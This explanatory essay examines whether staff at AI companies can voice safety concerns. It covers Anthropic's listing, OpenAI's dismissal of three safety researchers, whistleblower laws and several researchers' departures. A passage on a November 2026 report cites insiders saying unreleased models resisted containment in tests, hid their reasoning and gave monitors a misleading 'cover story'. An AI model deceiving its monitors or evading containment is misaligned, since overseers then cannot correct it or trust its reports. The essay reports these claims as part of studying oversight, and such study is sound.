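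Some Anthropic employees have promised part of their shares to charity. The company gives staff special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to these pledges, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Someone who has pledged most of her fortune loses little personally when the share price falls, but the charity gets less. If that charity works on AI safety, she could persuade herself that keeping quiet about Anthropic's faults does more good than mentioning them.

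Anthropic's founders are hard to reconcile with the idea that shares keep people quiet. Each of the seven owns more than $20 billion of the company's stock and generally cannot sell it for about six months after the listing. Yet Dario Amodei, the chief executive, talks about the dangers of AI more than almost anyone at the company. On the day of the listing, he said that the company's "most difficult safety work lies ahead of us", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

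Amodei is harder to dismiss than his staff, whose managers can fire them. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors cannot easily remove him. At least for Anthropic, this weakens Stuart Russell's claim that investors would dismiss any chief executive who stopped AI development alone.

### Did the listing change what staff may say?

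US law restricts how a company may promote its shares while it prepares to sell them, and lawyers often advise executives to say as little as possible during that time. When Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft of its offering documents, it gave no price and stressed that the announcement was not an offer to sell shares. There is no public evidence that Anthropic gave its employees new rules about discussing AI risk when it listed.

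The September warnings came after that filing. Besides Hubinger's, there was one from Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and he named commercial pressure as one reason companies kept going. The pending sale of shares evidently did not stop senior safety staff from talking about extinction in public, though junior employees may have felt less free to do so.

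Anthropic itself states in its offering documents that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An employee who says the same in an interview is repeating what the company has already told investors.

The risk disclosures in Anthropic's documents for investors are a poor test of how candid the company is willing to be, because a company that sells shares has to disclose serious risks and investors may sue if it leaves one out. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in those documents by playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

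Anthropic also told investors that outspokenness could hurt its business. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, the company wrote that its public positions on AI safety and regulation, and its executives' statements, had already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators. It listed investigations, lost government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its employees among the possible consequences. A foreign researcher at Anthropic who read this might reasonably worry that giving an interview could cause trouble for her colleagues.

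Now that the shares are trading, employees have to be more careful with information that could move the price. An engineer who tells a friend about an unannounced delay may break insider-trading law if the friend sells shares because of it. Pre-arranged selling plans could leave employees with more information they can't repeat, because one purpose of the plans is to let executives discuss sensitive business matters with staff more freely.

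The effect on critics inside Anthropic will take longer to see. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it, but it did so only nine days after trading began. A better comparison would track how often the same employees criticise Anthropic's own decisions through 2027, as they become able to sell more of their shares. If they become more critical soon after they sell, their shares probably discouraged them from criticising the company earlier.

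## What happens to employees who speak while still employed?

In September 2026 two Anthropic employees publicly agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and there is no sign that Anthropic punished either of them. About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had also been blunt online. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers called this a pretext.

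### Hubinger and Marks

At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. When his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

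He thought current models posed a low risk, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He worried about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but wrote that it had no plan yet for making such a system safe and was not clearly on track to find one.

The post was unusually frank about his own employer, and it came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the post could complicate the sale.

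Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He gave no figures, and as a team leader he may talk mostly to senior colleagues, while junior staff may not tell him their fears. But if he is right, some junior staff say little about extinction because they worry less, not because they are more afraid of their managers.

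Hubinger and Marks probably took less of a risk than it seemed. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes messages that Anthropic employees sent each other after Coxon resigned. One wrote that Coxon had only said "what we've all been saying", and another that he had taken "the group chat public". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still described Hubinger as the company's alignment lead.

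### Why a few researchers can afford to be blunt

The most sought-after researchers have less to fear from dismissal than most engineers do. Curi (2026) explains in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that AI companies need highly specialised scientists to keep improving their models, and that the best are extremely scarce. In 2025, competition for them pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

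If a company dismissed a top researcher for criticising it, a rival could hire her the same week and offer new shares to replace the ones she had lost. The company would lose her skills to a competitor, and some of her team might follow her. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how top researchers already move often between the leading companies, even when their employers offer enormous pay and vast computing resources.

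Curi adds that elite researchers often have favourable vesting terms, and that company rules leave them largely free to say what they like on X about the AI race. These researchers also seem to influence what their companies do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions depended mainly on what it was seeing in its own technology, and executives were also facing a growing political backlash against AI.

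Only a small group has this bargaining power, and it may not protect everyone in it. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led an influential paper on monitoring AI models. A company in a hurry may be more willing to lose someone who finds a model's flaws than someone who can make it more capable. Hubinger is also a safety researcher, so he may owe his freedom to speak more to Anthropic's tolerance than to his market value.

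### The dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang had all expressed alarm on X while they worked at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reproduces some of their posts. Wang, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that it was "hard to overstate how dangerous" it was to rush towards AI that improves itself. Balesni, like Hubinger, thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so.

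The three say they also raised concerns inside the company about new designs for models that would do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make misbehaviour harder to catch.

Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine some of its records, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, who was then Redwood's chief scientist.

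On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The most detailed account is a late-October *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security team questioned several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's chats with him.

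The security team found that some of the three had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set the messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

They say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company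 secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. She also says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied being the source of The Information's story. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and to tell staff clearly how they may work with such organisations. Balesni wrote separately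 that the company had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express carries in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that the investigation found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. But they agreed with the researchers about auditors and about keeping models easy to monitor.

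The researchers had feared that OpenAI might cut its ties with METR, but by late October it had not. OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### What outsiders can and cannot tell

The two sides agree on a lot. The three worked on safety and were outspoken, and OpenAI praises their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" in its statement. Korbak says he used Signal as well as OpenAI's internal Slack to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI says it had not approved Signal. Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email not meant for her.

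OpenAI and the three disagree about whether any secrets left the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed confidential details from a proposal before sharing it. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside. Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information, but OpenAI has publicly accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, not of speaking to reporters. Even if they had nothing to do with the story, they could have told Greenblatt something he was not supposed to know.

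They also disagree about OpenAI's motive. Korbak believes the company dismissed him because he kept warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. OpenAI's managers could also have found a real breach of the rules and welcomed it as a reason to dismiss critics. Even if there was a breach, they might not have dismissed a quieter employee for it.

OpenAI has not explained Wang's case well. Wang says the reason she was given was access to the email, but the company's spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what else she did. It may have good legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, as Mowshowitz accepts, but this leaves outsiders with only the researchers' version of the details.

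Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the investigation's findings. The Signal messages, which could have helped clear the researchers or confirm the company's suspicions, may no longer exist.

The researchers' account would look much stronger if some of the other employees the security team questioned had also sent disappearing messages to outsiders but rarely criticised the company, and had kept their jobs. There may well be such employees, since Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

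Many commentators judged the case by OpenAI's history. In April 2024 the company fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

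These cases are a reason to question OpenAI's explanation, but they are weak evidence about what happened in 2026. Each is disputed, and a company whose safety staff often complain will sometimes dismiss an employee who complained for an unrelated reason.

### Did colleagues become quieter?

Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral source, but frightened employees may be more likely to confide in him than in a reporter.

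Mowshowitz noticed that several former OpenAI employees criticised the dismissals in public, while current employees did not comment. Some current employees may have been afraid to speak, but others may have believed the company or thought it improper to discuss why a colleague had lost her job.

Wang warned staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next, without being told why". She wanted her former colleagues to take a stand, but the warning also gave them a reason to be afraid, and some may have decided to stay quiet instead.

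OpenAI's vague explanation probably makes this worse. The company said using Signal was not the only reason but did not give the others, so a cautious employee might stop using Signal and also avoid everything else the three had done, including criticising OpenAI on X.

Clearer rules about what employees can share could help. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its systems much like an employee's. It told its own staff to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. An Anthropic researcher who gets a question from METR can check whether it falls into one of those categories. Korbak wants every company to have rules this clear.

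If OpenAI employees have become more reluctant to speak, the effect may be much stronger on some subjects than others. In the same period, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Employees therefore run little risk by saying that AI in general is dangerous, but they may now hesitate to tell METR about a fault in an unreleased model.

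Researchers could measure the effect by counting named OpenAI employees' public criticisms of their own company before and after 1 October, and comparing the change with that at Anthropic and Google. A fall only at OpenAI would suggest that the dismissals had frightened employees. The count would miss conversations with auditors, which the dismissals may have discouraged most.

### Do anonymous sources replace open critics?

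On 24 November 2026, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said these models were hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading "cover story". Employees also feared executives would choose profit over safety, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

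These claims were much more specific than any Hubinger or Marks had made under their own names. They were also riskier, because OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct and could dismiss any current employee who spoke to Mills.

Staff were already speaking anonymously before the dismissals. In mid-September, a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google described private discussions about AI risk for the Irish Times article. Google researchers had spoken anonymously about publication rules in 2020, and people who knew OpenAI's economics team did the same in 2025. Mills had about twice as many sources as the September article, but that may be because reporters differ in whom they know and how long they spend on a story.

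Anonymous sources give the public details that named employees cannot, but readers have little way to judge how much those sources know. Mills does not say how many of the sources worked at each company or how senior they were, and some were outside both companies. A source could be a vice-president who has seen every test or a contractor who has only heard about one.

Anonymous employees also cannot easily answer questions. After the article appeared, Democratic congressman Greg Casar said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. To testify in public, they would have to give up the anonymity that let them speak.

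The companies could respond in general terms because no named person had made a specific accusation. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe".

Leaks can also endanger colleagues who speak openly. When managers look for the source of a story about safety, the obvious suspects are the employees who have complained about safety under their own names. If the three researchers are telling the truth about The Information's story, they lost their jobs because of an investigation into somebody else's leak.

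### Reporting a danger and publishing an opinion

When the news of the dismissals broke, Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Many people would call anyone who warns the public a whistleblower, but most whistleblower laws protect only people who give particular kinds of information to particular recipients, usually a public authority or someone responsible inside the company.

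An engineer might tell California's attorney general that her company is about to run a test that could release a dangerous model. Because she is reporting a danger to an authority, the law may protect her even if she discloses confidential facts. Most whistleblower laws do not cover her if she writes on X that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, because she is publishing an opinion, even though it reveals no secret. The US Constitution does not protect her from a private employer either, because its guarantee of free speech restrains only the government.

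| Law | Status in November 2026 | What it mainly protects | Does it cover an opinion on X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of catastrophic danger, or of breaches of SB 53, to officials or responsible people in the company | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in Congress | Reports of AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law and failures to deal with specific dangers | No |
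| EU whistleblower rules | In force, and extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Reports of breaches of certain EU laws | Only in narrow cases |
| US securities rules | In force | Reports of possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | In force | Employees acting together over pay or working conditions | Sometimes |

SB 53 is the law most relevant to the three researchers, assuming they worked in California. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents, which probably describes all three. The law also protects warnings to a manager with authority over them, so they would not have needed to go to the government to be protected.

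Balesni says he discussed his proposal about model designs with a board member and a senior executive. To rely on SB 53, he would need to have reasonably believed that OpenAI's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A court might find his proposal too general, because it concerns how the whole industry should design future models. The law would not cover his conversations with Greenblatt, because Greenblatt was neither a public official nor one of his managers.

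SB 53 could still help an employee prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can show that a dismissal was retaliatory, but under SB 53 an employee needs to show only that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. In such a case, OpenAI would have to explain its claim of a "breach of trust" to a court in far more detail than it has given the public.

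The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

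The bill would fill part of the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about in 2024. It would protect someone who reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if no other law requires a response. But it would offer little protection to someone who believes the whole industry is moving too fast.

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released another federal proposal, a draft bill that included whistleblower protections but would also override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The bill could override SB 53's protections for employees, depending on how Congress defined laws on model development.

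The EU's rules would help the three only if their work had a sufficient connection with an EU country. The rules are more useful to someone at a company's Paris or Dublin office who finds a breach of the AI Act. She could report it inside the company or to a public authority, but could go to the press only under the strict conditions that apply to other breaches of EU law.

The SEC forbids companies to impede anyone from contacting it about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. This rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but it protects only contact with the SEC, so it does not cover the contact the three say they had with METR and Redwood. Anthropic's staff have had additional protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against fraud at listed companies, since Anthropic listed its shares. For example,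 if Anthropic told investors that a model had passed a safety test it had failed, an employee who reported this to a manager, a federal agency or Congress could invoke the act.

Labour law comes closest to protecting public speech. The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union, and this can include talking to journalists. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, which may exclude team leaders such as Hubinger and Marks.

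Public criticism of a product is harder to defend under that law. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, could dismiss technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The leaflets did not mention the technicians' contract dispute with the station. An AI researcher who posts that her employer's chatbot is dangerous, without connecting this to working conditions, could face the same argument.

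OpenAI's remaining staff would be better protected if they jointly asked for written rules on talking to outside auditors. They would be asking what could get them fired, which is much closer to an ordinary workplace complaint than a warning about human extinction is.

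## What do researchers say once they have left?

When a researcher leaves an AI company, her managers can no longer fire her and the press office cannot block her interviews. If the company was keeping her from voicing her opinions, her public statements should change soon after she leaves. If they stay much the same, either the company was not restraining her or something that outlasts the job, such as a confidentiality agreement, still restrains her.

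Seven well-known departures between 2024 and 2026 allow a rough comparison of what researchers say before and after they leave. Most company researchers say little publicly about risk while employed, so there may be only a research paper or a company document to compare with the resignation letter. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is weak evidence because he became alarmed about AI and reached retirement at almost the same time.

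### Leike and Brundage, 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on ways to control AI far more intelligent than people. He was still at OpenAI in 2023 when he and Ilya Sutskever wrote, in the team's announcement on the company's website, that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet had a way to control it.

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote on X that leaving was "one of the hardest things I have ever done" because controlling AI systems was such an urgent problem, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*. He also wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) took their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, from that phrase.

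His opinion of the danger had hardly changed, but his criticism of OpenAI was new. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, and reportedly never provided it. A team leader who is still bargaining for computing power has a good reason to complain only inside the company, even if his contract allows him to criticize it publicly.

Leike posted his criticism about a week before OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, so either he had not signed one or he was willing to risk breaking it. Because he was one of the best-known safety researchers in the world, OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had taken his shares, but a junior member of his team could not count on the same protection.

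Later that month he joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. His criticism of OpenAI therefore helped his next employer, though a researcher who believed OpenAI neglected safety would naturally choose a company he thought was more careful.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI that October on better terms. Besides complaining that publishing had become too hard, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for human-level AI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His job had been to advise the company on its readiness, so he had probably told them this many times.

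Brundage became more critical of OpenAI over time. In March 2025 he accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2's release to make its past caution with that early language model look unnecessary. A comparison that stopped at his farewell post would miss this criticism. Some people may need a few months to feel that they no longer owe their old colleagues loyalty, and others may find more to criticise as time passes. Brundage has since founded a non-profit that promotes independent safety audits of AI companies, so he now has a professional interest in persuading people that companies cannot check themselves.

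### Jacob Coxon, 2026

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He is British, studied mathematics at Cambridge and won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, an Israeli account of his resignation. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Unlike Leike, who was a safety researcher, Coxon had helped to make the models more capable.

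According to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, but he concluded that it had joined the same race. In his resignation thread on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the following day.

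Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI, one of his two employers, had not really taken in how much was at stake. Staff at Anthropic, the other, understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates the thread into Turkish, also includes a more hopeful passage, in which he says that incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a pace. He was less hopeful about a global agreement, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

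Coxon owned no Anthropic shares when he left. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and that employees had to stay for six before their first shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested about two months later, shortly before the company's stock market listing in November.

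This is good evidence against the suspicion that warnings of extinction are a sales technique, but weaker evidence that Coxon was right. People can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief. He was also 27, with three years' experience in a scarce skill, so he could probably have found another well-paid job quickly.

Coxon also kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI. They would probably lose value if the public listened to him and governments slowed the company down, so he was speaking against his financial interest. Many people disagreed, and at Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked why he had not given up the shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and replied, "I like money, bro." He said he would donate the money if he thought that would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

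A few days later, after ridicule on social media, he promised to give the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations but did not name any. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which carries an interview by the news agency AFP, adds that he now plans to work for a non-profit, perhaps in safety research.

Coxon's most serious charge against Anthropic was less specific than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought people there were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

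These remarks are consistent with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly, because a company can follow safety rules while taking part in a race that is itself irresponsible. But anyone who read only the thread might have wrongly assumed that Coxon had seen Anthropic skip safety tests.

By November he sounded harsher. In September he had considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). At Stanford he said that leading AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep their employees from leaving in large numbers. Outside Anthropic's headquarters, among protesters calling for a ban on AI that can build its own successors, he told AFP that the company should refuse to develop such AI.

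He had not worked at Anthropic in those two months, so he probably had little new inside information. He may have changed his mind because of the companies' public conduct, including OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. The people around him had also changed, and a researcher who leaves colleagues he likes to join a campaign against their company faces less social pressure from them and more from the campaigners.

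He still had doubts about resigning. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more influence by staying and doing safety research, and that he might even go back.

### Are senior people calmer in the press than in private?

In his resignation thread, Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers who had not resigned choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* quotes the passage in full.

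If he is right, senior staff understate their fears in public, even though companies allow them to speak more often than other employees. Samuel Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority fits this, as do the messages Anthropic employees exchanged after Coxon resigned.

But Coxon named nobody and gave no examples, and it is unclear how many executives a pretraining researcher would have spoken to frankly. People also exaggerate in private. A manager who says over lunch that he is terrified might give a fairly low probability of disaster if asked to write down a number. People who speak carefully are not always hiding their beliefs, either. Someone who thinks the danger is great may speak calmly because he expects ministers to ignore him if he sounds frantic.

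The same week that Coxon said AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger said so too and kept his job at Anthropic, so Coxon did not need to leave to say it. Coxon also wrote that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, which would have been much harder for an employee to write.

### Hitzig, Sharma and Robinson, 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 because it was bringing advertising to ChatGPT, as she explained in an essay for the *New York Times*. Users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and she called these conversations an "archive of human candor". According to Scripps News, she feared that advertising built on them could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

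OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig thought that advertising revenue would eventually give OpenAI strong reasons to abandon those promises, and she compared the company with Facebook (Tech Brew, 2026).

Hitzig's argument depended on public announcements and the history of social media, so she could make it without revealing secrets. But a current employee would have found it awkward to publish, because it meant telling customers not to trust a promise OpenAI had just made. The advertisements were also new, so she may have objected as soon as she had reason to, in which case her essay is not evidence that OpenAI had silenced her for long.

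Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week. He wrote to his colleagues that "the world is in peril" and then posted the letter on X. AI was only one of several crises he mentioned, and he gave no specific reason for leaving, so it was hard to tell what he was accusing Anthropic of. He came closest to an accusation when he said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

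While at Anthropic, Sharma published research on how chatbots, including the company's own, flatter their users, which shows that the company let him report some unwelcome results. The letter was more emotional than his papers but much less precise, so the public learned how he felt about the company but very little about what it had done.

He is an unusual source because he said he wanted to become "invisible" and study poetry. Someone who plans to leave public life has little to gain from attention, but he also has no reason to stay and answer questions about what he meant.

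David Robinson left OpenAI around the beginning of October, after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* compares these reports to the leaflet that lists a medicine's risks and side effects.

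Robinson therefore left a long record from before his departure, but it was written on the company's behalf. A safety report describes the tests run on a model and the safeguards OpenAI added. The head of the project could not use it to say that the company launches models too often. Robinson made that criticism in an essay for the *Atlantic*, writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

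He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and then strengthening its safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which may be tolerable for an ordinary app but not for a system that could escape human control. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. According to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he also thought that the worst case could threaten human survival and that new laws alone would not fix the problem.

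OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had paused some training that summer, but Robinson said it did so after something had gone wrong.

### A sceptic who left

If companies hold back worried researchers, they may also hold back or encourage unworried ones. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known case. Meta sells advertising and gives away some of its models, so it had an interest in employing a famous scientist who said that fears of extinction were misplaced. If that interest explained his opinion, he should have become more worried, or at least quieter, after he left at the end of 2025.

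In 2024, while at Meta, Yann LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He has continued to dismiss the idea since leaving, and for the same reasons. He thinks language models, which learn mainly from text, will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become.

Like Leike, LeCun kept his opinion of the technology after leaving but became more critical of his former employer, Meta. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that Meta's staff had "fudged" the published test results of Llama 4, one of its language models, "a little bit", and he called the company's new head of AI inexperienced.

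LeCun's case is a weak test of whether companies encourage scepticism. He was also a professor at New York University and had a Turing Award, so Meta could not have harmed him much. He had said for years that language models were a dead end while Meta spent billions on them, which suggests that he already spoke freely at Meta. He left to found a start-up that builds a different kind of AI, so he needs investors to agree with him about the limits of language models.

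A better test would be an unknown engineer at Anthropic who privately thought talk of extinction was silly and then left. She might have kept quiet at work because her chief executive and most of her team disagreed with her. But she would have little reason to announce her view after leaving, and few newspapers would print an essay by a stranger who dismissed the risk.

### Comparing the seven

| Person and employer | Main risk discussed | Change in tone | Interests afterwards |
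|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI | Losing control of superhuman AI | Same view of the danger, new criticism of OpenAI | Joined Anthropic, a competitor |
| Brundage, OpenAI | Companies and governments unprepared for human-level AI | Mild at first, sharper about OpenAI months later | Founded a non-profit that promotes audits |
| LeCun, Meta | Thinks extinction risk is very small | Same view of the danger, new criticism of Meta | Founded an AI start-up with a different approach |
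| Hitzig, OpenAI | Manipulation of users through advertising | Public criticism of a new product plan | Probably kept some OpenAI shares |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Several global crises, including AI | More emotional and less precise than his research | Planned to study poetry |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Human extinction | No well-known earlier statements; harsher about the companies by November | Pledged to donate his OpenAI shares; plans non-profit work |
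| Robinson, OpenAI | Accidents and loss of control | From official safety reports to open criticism | Probably kept some OpenAI shares |

None of the seven is known to have reversed their view of how dangerous AI is, but most became more critical of a particular company. This fits the expectation that jobs and contracts restrain criticism of an employer more than they restrain talk about AI in general.

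However, the same disagreement may lead someone both to resign from a company and to criticise it. Robinson, for example, might have thought OpenAI careful enough until the accidents of summer 2026, then changed his mind and left within weeks. His essay would look like a view that the company had suppressed, although he had only just formed it. To know whether he had held the view earlier, one would need to know what he had told colleagues a year before.

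### Leavers the public does not hear from

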